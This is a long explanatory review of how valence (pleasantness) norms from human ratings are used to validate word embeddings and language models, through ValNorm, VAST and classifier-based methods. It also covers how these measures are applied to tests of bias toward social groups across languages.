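Bellezza and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the average ratings of men and women, but women rated pleasant words as more pleasant and unpleasant words as more unpleasant than men did. Their ratings differed reliably on 19 unpleasant words, and men rated all 19 as less unpleasant. A correlation does not measure this kind of difference. It would still be 1 if women's average rating of every word were exactly twice as far from the midpoint as men's.

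Warriner and colleagues report lower correlations between groups: 0.79 between men and women, 0.82 between people under 30 and people aged 30 or over, and 0.83 between people with more and less education. The correlation between men and women is low partly because each word has only about 8 ratings from men and 13 from women. Given the published spread of the ratings, samples of this size would correlate at only about 0.85 even if men and women had identical views, so the real difference between the sexes is modest. The correlation of 0.96 between the American norms and Finnish ones therefore doesn't mean that Americans agree better with Finns than American men do with American women. The Finnish comparison uses all the American raters and covers just 203 words, while the comparison by sex covers the whole list.

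The same researchers note that valence ratings differ between groups at the 1% significance level for fewer than 100 words. Chance alone would produce up to about 139 such words in a list of 13,915, so the count is no evidence of a general difference. But the differences between men and women cluster in a few topics. Men rated weapons, especially firearms, and many taboo words and sexual terms more positively than women did.

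Age made little difference to how often raters agreed in the first NRC list. Pairs of raters over 35 made the same choice 57.6% of the time, against 56.1% for pairs aged 35 or under. The gap is statistically significant because there were more than a million pairs.

Little is known about whether valence ratings differ with raters' politics. Warriner and colleagues recorded sex, age and education, and Mohammad asked about age, gender, country and personality, so neither list can be used to compare conservatives' ratings with progressives'. This missing information could matter a great deal for a word like "gun", though it hardly matters for "happiness".

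Individual raters disagree most about words whose average is near the middle of the scale. This is partly because ratings can vary less when their average is close to either end. On a scale from 1 to 9, the largest possible standard deviation for a word with average m is √((9 − m)(m − 1)), which is 4 when m is 5 but only 1.9 when m is 8.5. A word can average 8.5 only if nearly everyone rates it highly, but it can average 5 if raters are all indifferent or sharply divided. Warriner and colleagues found that ratings of swear words, taboo words and sexual terms vary more than ratings of other words with the same average. They publish the standard deviation for every word, which would let researchers distinguish words that raters feel neutral about from words they disagree about, but a test that correlates a model's scores with average ratings does not use this information.

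### Words for people and groups

The lists also contain words for people, and the ratings of these words reflect attitudes. In the ratings from Warriner and colleagues, "firefighter" is positive and "police officer" is negative, while "lawyer", "dentist" and "manager" fall below the median for the whole list. Sexually transmitted diseases are rated among the most negative diseases, which matches surveys about stigma. The researchers reasonably present such ratings as a way to study attitudes, but this means the ratings are not neutral facts about vocabulary.

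Most words on the 1986 list are unrelated to social groups, which is how Toney-Wails and Caliskan describe the list, but it also includes "girl", "woman", "nazi" and "whore". A few words hardly affect a correlation over 399, and "woman" and "nazi" are not among the 381 words used to calculate the figure of 0.97. The problem is larger in a lexicon of 55,001 entries. Mohammad warns that the NRC scores may preserve historical associations with identity groups, and suggests that asking raters what most English speakers think helps to some extent. It could also make the problem worse, because raters who don't hold a prejudice may still report it as the common view.

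If raters score words for a disliked group as unpleasant, a model that also represents the group as unpleasant will get a higher validation score. This agreement may show that the model has learned human valence, but for that group it has learned the bias that an attitude test is meant to detect. Researchers can avoid the problem by leaving words for groups out of the validation list.

### Norms that models produce

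Rating single words is cheap. Warriner and colleagues paid 75 cents for each completed list, so 20 valence ratings for each of the 13,915 words cost about $650, before fees and repeats. But there are far more phrases than words, and many languages have few or no norms, so researchers have long tried to calculate missing norms. In 2012, Yves Bestgen and Nadja Vincze estimated a word's valence by averaging the ANEW norms of its 30 nearest neighbours in a space built from word co-occurrence. The estimates correlated at 0.71 with human ratings.

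In *Quantifying Valence and Arousal in Text with Multilingual Pre-trained Transformers*, Mendes and Martins (2023) trained a language model on 34 sets of human ratings in 13 languages and reached 0.83 for single words. They split each set in half for training and testing, but NRC VAD contains all the words that Warriner and colleagues rated. So the model could have trained on a word's score in one list before predicting its score in the other, and 0.83 is a generous estimate of how well it would do on new words.

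General chatbots need no such training. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) used ChatGPT-4o to produce valence norms for phrases. The researchers tested different prompts on the single words from Warriner and colleagues, then used the best one on the phrases.

Current evidence suggests this is safe in English. Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *From Monolingual to Bilingual*, asked two open models whether ANEW words were positive or negative. Llama-3.3 matched the human labels 99% of the time and Qwen2.5 matched them 96% of the time. When the words and prompts were in Dutch, these figures fell to 56% and 21%, and in Chinese they were 87% and 35.5%. Strict scoring explains some of the drop, because an answer such as "joyful" counted as wrong when the label was "positive". The labels also came from English speakers, so even a model that imitated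 Dutch speakers perfectly would disagree with some of them.

In *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure*, Ries, Deas and McKeown (2026) cite Nemati and colleagues (2026), who use language models to extend existing lexicons, and Hagihara and Miyazawa, who warn about bias and calibration. In their own experiments with French and Spanish emotion words, they could recover the valence ratings of the English translations from the models' internal values more easily than native speakers' ratings of the words themselves. If the models' answers also lean toward English, the French and Spanish norms they produce will partly reflect English ratings.

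Using model-made norms to test other models is circular. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so they can share errors. If people rate a phrase 7 and two models both rate it 4, testing one model against the other's norms will show perfect agreement. The human ratings may also have been in the models' training data, since ANEW and its successors have been public for years, so 99% agreement on ANEW could partly reflect memorization. Choosing a prompt by its fit to existing norms is also circular, because the new norms will then reflect the beliefs of the people who rated the old ones, including their beliefs about groups.

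Researchers can still use model-generated norms to choose balanced materials for an experiment with people, because the participants' responses can reveal a bad norm. Testing whether a model represents valence as humans do requires new human ratings, preferably of words or phrases that are not in any published list.

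## How does ValNorm work, and what has it shown?

ValNorm tests whether an embedding orders words by pleasantness as people do. Toney-Wails and Caliskan built it from existing parts: lists of human ratings, the seed words from the 1998 IAT and the SC-WEAT formula. Each embedding's ValNorm score is a single correlation.

### The procedure

The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a list of words with human valence ratings, such as the 399 words from Bellezza and colleagues, and look up each word's vector.
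2. Look up the vectors of the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant seed words.
3. Calculate the SC-WEAT effect size of every word on the list, with the seed words as the two attribute sets.
4. Calculate the Pearson correlation between these effect sizes and the human ratings.

For other languages, researchers first translate the seed words and ask native speakers to check them.

ValNorm uses the human ratings only in the last step. A system trained on ratings can search all 300 dimensions for anything that predicts them, but SC-WEAT defines pleasantness using only the seed words. ValNorm therefore tests the same formula and seed words that researchers later apply to groups of people.

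This check should come before any test of attitudes toward groups, because there are no agreed correct pleasantness ratings for groups. If a group's names come out close to "filth" and "grief", the training text may have treated the group badly, or the embedding may represent pleasantness poorly, and a researcher can't tell which from the names alone. But people agree about how pleasant "hatred" and "rainbow" are, so a researcher can check whether the method works on those words. A low ValNorm score is a good reason to distrust any attitude test on the same embedding, though a test can still be unreliable when the score is high.

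### Results in English

Toney-Wails and Caliskan scored seven widely used English embeddings, trained on sources including web pages, news, tweets and film subtitles. With the 1986 word list, their ValNorm scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.88.

The researchers also ran six established tests on the same embeddings. Five of these correlate the cosine between two words' vectors with people's ratings of how similar the words are. The sixth has nearly 20,000 analogy questions, such as "man is to king as woman is to what?" ValNorm with the 1986 list scored higher than all six on every embedding. With the longer lists, ANEW and the one from Warriner and colleagues, it consistently scored higher than three of the similarity tests.

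Toney-Wails and Caliskan conclude that ValNorm is a better way to evaluate embeddings, but a high score can also mean that a test is easy. An evaluation is most useful when it separates good embeddings from bad ones, and seven quite different embeddings scored within 0.06 of each other on ValNorm. The comparison shows that pleasantness is easier to recover from word co-occurrence than fine differences in similarity are.

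The experiment on corpus size supports the same conclusion. The researchers drew random samples of 89 million lines of subtitles, ranging from 50% of the lines down to 0.001%, and trained an embedding on each. Increasing the sample from 10% to 50% raised the ValNorm score by 0.03, and using all the lines added another 0.01. They suggest using ValNorm to check whether a corpus is large enough for bias analysis. That works as a minimum requirement, but first names can be much rarer than "happy" or "murder", so a corpus may have plenty of text for the rated words and too little for the names.

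One of the seven embeddings, ConceptNet Numberbatch, combines GloVe and word2vec vectors with a database of general knowledge, and its makers adjusted it to reduce prejudice about ethnicity, religion and gender. It scored 0.86 on ValNorm. Toney-Wails and Caliskan infer that valence norms are independent of social group biases. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one embedding that differs from the others in several ways. But if the adjustment worked as intended, an embedding can lose much of its group bias and keep its valence norms, so a ValNorm score cannot be used to measure how much group bias an embedding contains.

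### Seven languages and two centuries

To compare languages, the researchers used fastText embeddings, which another team had trained in the same way for 157 languages. The last column of the table gives the correlation between each language's human ratings and the English ones.

| Language | Words scored | ValNorm score | Human ratings, correlation with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 381 | 0.87 | – |
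| Chinese | 269 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Portuguese | 381 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Spanish | 381 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| German | 370 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Polish | 375 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Turkish | 379 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

Toney-Wails and Caliskan take these scores as evidence that valence norms are shared across cultures, but each score compares an embedding only with ratings in its own language. If Turkish speakers found vomit pleasant and rainbows unpleasant, and wrote accordingly, a Turkish embedding could still match their ratings perfectly. The evidence that the norms are shared is in the last column, which shows that people in different countries gave similar ratings. The ValNorm scores show that embeddings in each language reflect those ratings fairly well.

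Turkish has the lowest value in both columns. This may be because the embedding is worse, the translated seed words fit less well, or the Turkish ratings contain more noise. The design can't distinguish between these explanations.

The historical experiment tests stability more directly, because it compares every embedding with the same ratings from 1986. Its 20 embeddings each cover one decade of English text, from the 1800s through the 1990s. The ValNorm scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.82, even though the vocabulary for the 1800s contained only 280 of the rated words, compared with 397 for the 1990s.

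This is good evidence that the broad ordering of English words by pleasantness has lasted for two centuries, though individual words may have changed. If a random 4% of the words on a balanced list (12 words out of 300) reversed their valence, the correlation would shrink by about 8%, from 0.82 to 0.75, which is the whole range of the historical scores. The researchers could not run their tests of flowers, weapons and gender on these embeddings because most of the necessary words were missing, so the 200-year result cannot be compared with a social bias over the same period.

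### Do social biases vary more than valence?

The paper's central claim is that people everywhere share the valence of non-social words, while biases about social groups differ between cultures. To support it, Toney-Wails and Caliskan ran three WEATs in all seven languages and calculated the variance of each test's effect sizes. It was 0.13 for flowers and insects, 0.09 for instruments and weapons, and 0.45 for gender and science, which compares words for science and the arts with male and female words. They note that IAT results from 34 countries also show national differences in the association between gender and science.

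Three tests are few for a general claim about social biases, and seven languages are few for comparing variances. In a standard F-test on two sets of seven values, one variance must be about 5.8 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The variance for gender and science is 3.5 times that for flowers and insects, and 5.0 times that for instruments and weapons. If we average the two smaller variances, the ratio is 4.1 and the threshold falls to about 3.7, so the evidence for a difference is suggestive but not secure.

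A single language can also account for most of a variance like this. If six languages had an effect size of 1.0 and the seventh had −0.8, the variance would be about 0.40.

### The Polish result and grammatical gender

In Polish embeddings, science words were closer to female words than to male ones, the opposite of the usual stereotype. Toney-Wails and Caliskan traced this to grammatical gender, since most of the science words in the Polish IAT are feminine nouns. When they removed grammatical gender from the embeddings, the result moved toward the stereotype that Polish people show on the IAT.

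In Spanish, articles and adjectives change form to match a noun's gender, and in Polish, adjectives and past-tense verbs do. Feminine nouns and words for women therefore both keep appearing next to feminine forms. Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, found that this draws the vectors of same-gender nouns together even when the nouns name objects. Onnis and Lim, in *Distributed semantic representations of inanimate nouns are gender biased in gendered languages*, found the effect in 26 languages. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) describes the interference with bias tests as inevitable in gendered languages.

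The effect of grammatical gender can be larger than the social bias. McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, trained embeddings on subtitles of the same films and programmes in four languages. In German and Spanish, masculine object nouns were closer to male words and feminine ones to female words, with an effect size of 1.9. The test of career and family gave 0.85 in German and 1.0 in Spanish, neither of them significant. When the researchers reduced every word to its dictionary form before training, which removes most gender endings, the grammatical effect nearly disappeared.

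Four of the seven ValNorm languages (German, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish) have masculine and feminine nouns, so some of the 0.45 probably reflects differences in grammar rather than in beliefs about women and science.

This problem affects the flower test much less, because its attribute words are not divided by gender. In German, for example, six of the ten flowers and nine of the ten insects are feminine, but the pleasant and unpleasant seed words both include nouns of each gender, so grammatical gender has little effect on the result.

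The contrast between the flower and gender tests is hard to interpret because they differ both in whether the targets are linked to a social group and in whether the attributes measure valence. A fairer comparison would use pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes in both tests, with social groups as targets in one of them.

### Other tests across languages

In *Are We Consistently Biased?*, Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) translated the WEAT word lists into six languages and tested embeddings trained on each language's Wikipedia. The table shows three of their tests, with variances calculated from the published effect sizes.

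| Test | English | German | Spanish | Italian | Croatian | Russian | Turkish | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 1.67 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.28 | 1.21 | 0.02 |
| Instruments, weapons | 1.55 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 1.46 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Gender, career and family | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.72 | 1.83 | 1.87 | 1.85 | 0.01 |

Here a gender stereotype varies less than either valence test. This is a weak counterexample, because Lauscher and Glavaš left the male and female names in English, so even the Croatian test uses "Paul" and "Lisa". These names may mostly refer to the same foreign celebrities in every Wikipedia. Their test of gender and science did vary, with an effect size of 1.30 in English and 0.05 in German. Whether social biases appear to differ between languages therefore depends heavily on which bias a researcher tests.

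The formula for d makes the comparison harder still. Suppose that the two target sets are equally large and equally spread out, and let g be the gap between their means divided by the standard deviation within each set. Then

d = g / √(1 + g²/4)

As g grows, d rises more slowly and approaches its limit of 2. It rises by 0.41 when g goes from 0.5 to 1, but by only 0.07 when g goes from 3 to 3.5. For small differences between languages, the variance of d is about (1 − d²/4)³ times the variance of g. That factor is 0.13 when d is around 1.4, the average for flowers and insects in the table, and 0.68 when d is around 0.7, roughly the average for gender and science in the same study.

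Equal differences between languages would therefore produce about five times as much variance in the gender and science test, close to the ratio that Toney-Wails and Caliskan found. If their average effects were similar, the limit on d could explain most of the contrast they found, even if the underlying associations vary equally.

Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Global Voices, Local Biases*, extended the tests to 24 languages, mostly using contextual embeddings. Their test of words for LGBTQ and straight people against pleasant and unpleasant words comes closest to the missing comparison. The results differed between languages, as we would expect if the claim about social biases is right.

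But the results of their flower test weren't uniform either. A multilingual model linked flowers with pleasantness in Thai, while a model trained only on Thai showed a significant association in the opposite direction. Mukherjee and colleagues favour the Thai model's result, because some Thais regard certain insects as delicacies. This explanation is weak, because their own Thai annotator said eating insects was common but didn't connect it with liking or disliking them, and the standard list consists of insects like fleas, bedbugs and cockroaches. Since the two models produced opposite results for the same language, the difference could easily come from the models rather than from Thai culture, and Mukherjee and colleagues themselves call WEAT an inconsistent metric.

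Translation also adds noise. Mukherjee and colleagues usually found larger effects with human translations than with machine translations. In German, a significant gender bias disappeared when they replaced Google's translations with human ones and added gendered forms and words specific to German.

The lists that Toney-Wails and Caliskan published also contain mistakes. The Chinese list of weapons includes the word for a social club, and the Chinese and Polish lists of insects have the verb "fly" instead of the insect. The Portuguese list of instruments has *superada*, "surpassed", in place of "trumpet". Mistakes like these mostly add noise to a test, so the results for flowers and instruments may be more consistent across languages than the published variances suggest.

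### Comparing valence directions

Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, compare valence across languages without translated seed words. They use English, Polish and French embeddings that other researchers had rotated into a shared space, so that words with the same meaning lie close together. In each language, they fit the direction that best predicts human valence ratings. They then calculate the cosine between two languages' directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost always have a cosine near 0.

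The table gives 95% intervals for these cosines. The French ratings do not include dominance.

| Languages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Polish | 0.87–0.89 | 0.79–0.82 | 0.64–0.72 |
| English, French | 0.69–0.80 | 0.64–0.73 | – |
| Polish, French | 0.64–0.75 | 0.65–0.74 | – |

Sikora and colleagues conclude that valence is mostly shared, and more so than arousal or dominance. The English and Polish results support both claims. With French, valence is still far more similar than expected by chance, but no longer clearly more similar than arousal. This may be because the French list supplied only 993 words, against 13,541 for English. A direction fitted to fewer words is less precise, which lowers the cosine even when the true directions are identical.

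The method itself produces some of the agreement. The shared space depends on pairs of translated words, and people rate translated words similarly, so the fitted directions should be similar too. But rotating a space preserves the distances between its words, so the cosines would still fall if Polish writers grouped pleasant and unpleasant things very differently from English writers. The study therefore adds modest support for shared valence within three European languages. It includes no tests of social groups, so it provides no evidence on whether social biases vary more.

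The remaining differences are hard to interpret as cultural. For example, one group of words at the English end includes "unblocked" and "indeffed", which are jargon from disputes over blocked accounts on Wikipedia.

### What a high score leaves open

Most words on the 1986 list have extreme ratings, which raises a model's correlation with the ratings, just as it raises the correlation between two sets of human ratings. If the model's random error stays the same, a score of 0.88 would fall to 0.79 on a list whose ratings have half the variance, and to 0.68 on one with a quarter.

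This probably explains much of why ANEW and the list from Warriner and colleagues give lower ValNorm scores. With a different embedding, Sikora and colleagues reached a correlation of only 0.77 on 13,817 English words, even though they fitted the direction to the ratings.

A model can also achieve a high correlation without capturing much about how pleasant or unpleasant each word is. If it labeled every word correctly as pleasant or unpleasant but made no finer distinctions, its labels would correlate at 0.87 with ratings spread evenly along the scale, and more strongly with ratings bunched at the two ends. SC-WEAT scores are graded, so embeddings may well capture more than this. But a score of 0.88 on the 1986 list is weak evidence that they distinguish "nice" from "wonderful", and differences between social groups may be about that size.

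Correlation also doesn't depend on the zero point. If three words have effect sizes of 1.5, 0.2 and −1.4, adding 0.5 to each leaves the correlation with human ratings unchanged, although the middle word goes from nearly neutral to clearly pleasant. ValNorm can therefore support a claim that an embedding represents one thing as more pleasant than another, but not that it represents something as unpleasant in absolute terms. Single-target scores for groups are often easy to read as absolute.

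The rated words also overlap with the seed words, because Greenwald and colleagues picked their pleasant and unpleasant words from the 1986 norms. When "vomit" is both a seed word and a word to be scored, it is compared with itself, which gives a cosine of 1. This widens the gap between its average similarities to the two sets of seed words but also raises the standard deviation in the denominator, so the overlap could raise or lower the final score. Leaving the seed words out of the rated list would show which.

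The gap between ordinary words and names is more serious. Lauscher and Glavaš trained embeddings on the English Wikipedia with three algorithms, including CBOW, a version of word2vec, and ran the 2017 attitude tests on each set of embeddings.

| Targets | CBOW | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.67 |
| Instruments, weapons | 1.38 | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| European American, African American names (IAT list) | −0.28 | 1.16 | −0.09 |
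| European American, African American names (résumé list) | −0.35 | 1.36 | −0.17 |
| European American, African American names (résumé list, 8 seed words per side) | −0.36 | 1.40 | −0.18 |

All three embeddings pass the flower and weapon tests with large effects. GloVe also shows a large preference for European American names, while the other two show no significant difference. FastText has the strongest results for flowers and weapons but almost no effect for names, so its accuracy on ordinary words would not have predicted its results for groups.

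Lauscher and Glavaš suggest that fastText is less sensitive to biased co-occurrence because it also builds vectors from parts of words. The names may also be too rare in Wikipedia for some algorithms to learn reliable vectors for them. Either way, the training text was the same, so the disagreement comes from the algorithms.

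## How is valence measured inside language models?

Toney-Wails and Caliskan designed ValNorm for static embeddings, in which each word has one vector. A language model starts with a fixed vector for each word and revises it in a series of layers, based on the surrounding words. GPT-2 has 12 layers, so it produces 12 revised vectors for "rainbow", which vary with the sentence.

Valence is already present in the input vectors. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) sorted the 50,265 input vectors of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, into 200 clusters. One cluster centres on words like "horrible" and "disgusting", and another on words like "fantastic" and "amazing". But a third puts "excitement" with "sadness" and "anxiety", so it groups emotion words regardless of valence. Other clusters group words by capitalisation, ending or part of speech. Valence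 is only one of many properties that bring input vectors close together, and it is harder to measure in the later layers.

### Why cosine similarity fails in the later layers

Ono and colleagues found that randomly sampled vectors from GPT-2 had an average cosine of almost 1. Researchers call such a space anisotropic because its vectors crowd into a narrow range of directions. In *VAST*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) traced the anisotropy in the model's top layer to 8 of the 768 numbers in each vector, which make up more than 80% of its length.

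For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98, because they share a large first number. Without that number, they point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1.

In GPT-2, the large numbers vary from word to word, apparently for grammatical reasons. If they were the same for every word, SC-WEAT could largely correct for them, since dividing by the standard deviation stretches small differences out again. Wolfe and Caliskan isolated the large numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The 11 leading components predicted whether a sentence was grammatical as well as the complete vectors did. Eight components of a word's vector were also slightly better than the rest of it at predicting whether the next word was a noun. Cosine similarity mixes this grammatical variation with differences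 in meaning.

Newer models also have a few outsized dimensions that would otherwise dominate comparisons between their vectors, so Ries and colleagues rescaled every dimension of the vectors from Qwen3, Ministral 3 and Gemma 3.

Language models also split uncommon words into pieces. GPT-2 has a single vector for 8,421 of the 13,915 words in the list from Warriner and colleagues, and splits the other 5,494. For unsplit words, valence scores correlate with human ratings at 0.70 in the input layer. For split words, the correlation peaks at only 0.46, in layer 8, after the model has combined the pieces. The vector for the last piece gives the best results because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the vector for the first piece contains nothing about later ones. Split words are also rarer, and Wolfe and Caliskan did not control for frequency, so splitting may explain only part of the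 gap. Either way, a test that uses uncommon names is likely to rely on vectors that reflect valence less accurately.

### VAST and the effect of context

VAST, the Valence-Assessing Semantics Test, adapts ValNorm to vectors that change with context. Wolfe and Caliskan put each rated word into a sentence, ran the sentence through GPT-2 and calculated a ValNorm score at every layer. They used four kinds of context:

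- **Random:** a sentence from Reddit that contains the word.
- **Bleached:** "This is", followed by the word.
- **Aligned:** a sentence that matches the word's human rating, such as "It is very pleasant to think of" before a pleasant word.
- **Misaligned:** a sentence that clashes with the rating, such as the same phrase before an unpleasant word.

In layer 8, the random, bleached and misaligned scores were within 0.01 of each other, which suggests that the vectors mostly reflected the word itself. By layer 11, the bleached score was 0.76 and the misaligned score was 0.55. The sentence around a word can therefore change its measured valence considerably, by an amount that depends on the layer.

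The scores fell in the top layer in all four contexts. To recover the valence signal, Wolfe and Caliskan subtracted the average vector m from each vector v, then removed the leading principal components u₁ to uₖ:

v′ = (v − m) − Σ [(v − m) · uᵢ] uᵢ

The table gives the top-layer scores on the 1986 word list, before and after they removed eight components.

| Context | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
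| Random | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Bleached | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Aligned | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Misaligned | 0.14 | 0.54 |

This operation does not remove valence. It removes other variation that was hiding valence.

The best scores came from layers below the top. In layer 8 of GPT-2, after removing two components, Wolfe and Caliskan reached 0.87 with bleached sentences and 0.90 with aligned ones. A larger model, GPT-Neo, reached 0.89 and 0.93. The bleached scores are the fair comparison with static embeddings, and they are about as good as the best static score, ValNorm's 0.88. Wolfe and Caliskan present the aligned scores as better than ValNorm's, but a word's human rating determines which of five aligned templates it is placed in, and the template alone would correlate at about 0.98 with ratings spread evenly along the scale.

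Removing the eight components also made the results of 8 of 10 WEAT bias tests on GPT-2 more consistent with human stereotypes. The unprocessed vectors had made the model look less biased than it was. Some of the effect sizes, especially those for names, depended on how many components the researchers removed. A researcher could therefore try several numbers and pick the one that gives the desired result, so it would be safer to choose the number using the valence ratings before running any test on groups.

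Removing the leading principal components can also remove the valence a researcher wants to measure. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) cites a finding by Hollis and Westbury that valence is among the leading principal components of static embeddings.

### A valence direction from a classifier

Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023), in *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, left the vectors unaltered and looked for a better direction to measure them on. Their method has four steps:

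1. Run each of the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant seed words through the model by itself, and take its vector from one layer.
2. Train a linear support vector classifier on these 50 vectors. It finds the flat boundary that separates the two sets with the widest possible margin.
3. Use the classifier's weights, one for each dimension, as the valence direction. This direction is at right angles to the boundary and points to the pleasant side.
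4. Project any other vector onto the direction to get its valence score.

If v is the vector and u is the direction, the score is (v · u)/(u · u).

The cosine method also amounts to projecting each word's vector onto a direction, the difference between the average pleasant and average unpleasant vectors. If the two averages differ by chance on a large grammatical component, that component distorts every score. The classifier can give such a component a small weight if the component does not help separate pleasant from unpleasant words.

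A classifier can almost always separate 50 seed words perfectly in a space of 768 dimensions, even if their labels are random. The researchers therefore tested it on other words by calculating a ValNorm score for the 1986 list at every layer. In the top layer of GPT-Neo, the score was 0.81 with the classifier and 0.56 with cosines. The classifier also did better than cosines in the top layers of the other four models, but RoBERTa still reached only 0.48.

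These scores are probably a little too high, because up to 50 of the 399 rated words were also seed words used to train the classifier, which had already placed them on the correct sides. The scores also depend on the layer. In the middle layers of GPT-Neo, cosines reach 0.82 and the classifier reaches 0.87, so most of the classifier's advantage is in the top layers.

### The word "person" in 4,096 sentences

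To measure bias, Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues scored the word "person" at the end of a phrase of group labels, rather than the labels themselves. The phrase began "a young thin" and ended, for example, "female person". "Person" comes last because GPT-Neo, like GPT-2, processes text from left to right, so only the final word can draw on all the labels.

They used 12 pairs of labels, including young and old, white and black, and Christian and Muslim. Choosing one label from each pair gives 2¹² = 4,096 phrases, and each label appears in half of them. For a pair with labels A and B, the effect size is

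d = (mean score of "person" with A − mean score of "person" with B) / standard deviation of all 4,096 scores

A positive d for cisgender and transgender means that "person" is more pleasant after "cisgender" than after "transgender". The largest average effects across the five models were 0.60 for this pair, 0.48 for affluent and destitute, and 0.42 for heterosexual and homosexual. The table gives the results for these three pairs, and for smart and stupid, by model. The second column is the classifier's ValNorm score in the top layer, which the bias tests also use.

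| Model | ValNorm score | Cisgender, transgender | Affluent, destitute | Heterosexual, homosexual | Smart, stupid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 0.73 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.81 | 0.24 | 1.10 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| RoBERTa | 0.48 | 1.22 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| T5 | 0.83 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| XLNet | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The average effect of 0.60 for cisgender and transgender describes none of the models well, because two have very large effects and three have small ones. One of the two large effects comes from RoBERTa, where the valence direction is least reliable. Without RoBERTa, the average is 0.45. The effect for sexual orientation is smaller but more consistent, with four of the five models between 0.35 and 0.64.

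The last column is a useful check, because "stupid" is an unpleasant word whoever it describes. Any measure of how labels affect the valence of "person" should detect the difference between a smart person and a stupid one, but in ALBERT and T5 the effect is about zero. In T5, an "ignorant" person also scores as more pleasant than an "educated" one (d = −0.22), even though T5 has the highest ValNorm score of the five models. A direction that works on single words processed alone, as in the validation, can evidently fail on one word after a dozen labels, as in the bias test.

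T5's largest effect is for sex (−0.93, in favour of women), but this may partly reflect the position of the label rather than a strong attitude. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues kept the labels in a fixed order, with "male" or "female" right before "person" and "smart" or "stupid" much earlier. They note that testing every order would take about 2 trillion sentences, but a few thousand random orders would have been enough to estimate the effect of position.

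A smaller experiment on GPT-Neo did vary the order of the labels. The researchers took five pairs of labels, generated all 3,840 possible phrases and examined the most pleasant 10% and the least pleasant 10%. "Heterosexual" appeared in 94% of the most pleasant phrases, while "homosexual" appeared in more than 99% of the least pleasant ones. "Transgender" appeared in 93% of the least pleasant phrases, compared with 7% for "cisgender". This is strong evidence that "homosexual" and "transgender" lower the measured valence of "person" in GPT-Neo, although "gay" might give a different result from "homosexual".

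### Effect sizes that compete with each other

In this design, a large effect size for one label pair limits how large the others can be. Each label pair appears in every combination with the others, so a pair with a gap of g between its two means contributes (g/2)² to the variance of the 4,096 scores. Since the effect size d is g divided by the standard deviation of the scores, d²/4 is the share of the total variance from that pair. The shares cannot add up to more than 1, so the squares of the 12 effect sizes cannot add up to more than 4.

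The squares of the published values add up to about 3.5 for both GPT-Neo and RoBERTa. GPT-Neo has six positive effects of 0.5 or more, the most of any model, but this count only shows that its variance is spread over more pairs, while RoBERTa's is concentrated in a few. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues take the count as support for the view that larger and better models are more biased, though neither the count nor the sum of squares measures how large the gaps are.

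An effect size also depends on which other labels are in the phrases. The labels "affluent" and "destitute" account for about 30% of the variance in GPT-Neo. Leaving them out would raise every other effect size by about a fifth, even if the other gaps stayed the same.

### Valence before and after self-reflection

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the classifier method to four chat models in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*. Their framework, ReBias-Lens, compares the valence of "person" before and after a model is asked to reconsider its answer.

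They first checked the valence direction against the ratings from Bellezza and colleagues, using different pieces of split words.

| Model | Correlation, first piece | Correlation, last piece | Fall in Global Valence Fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.41 | 0.86 | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.87 | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 0.84 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | 0.75 | 86% |

The results are close to those for good static embeddings when the last piece is used, but the same models seem to represent valence badly when the first piece is used. A researcher who picked the wrong piece could therefore mistake a measurement error for a fault in the model.

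In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues give the model a phrase with 12 labels, and the model classifies the phrase as matching common expectations, contradicting them or impossible to evaluate. They then send a second message with an instruction to avoid bias and the same phrase. They project the vector for "person" onto the valence direction in both messages.

The Valence Fluctuation measure has two versions. The global version is the variance of the valence scores over all combinations of labels, so it would be zero if changing the labels never changed the valence of "person". The local version is the effect size d for one pair of labels, as in the 2023 study.

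Global Valence Fluctuation fell by at least 73% on average in every model. The two instructions that mentioned bias reduced it by an average of 89% and 84%, but a version without this guidance still reduced it by 69%. Much of the effect may therefore come from repeating the phrase later in a longer conversation, where the labels could have less influence on "person". A control that asked the model to check the spelling would help separate the effect of repetition from that of reflecting on bias.

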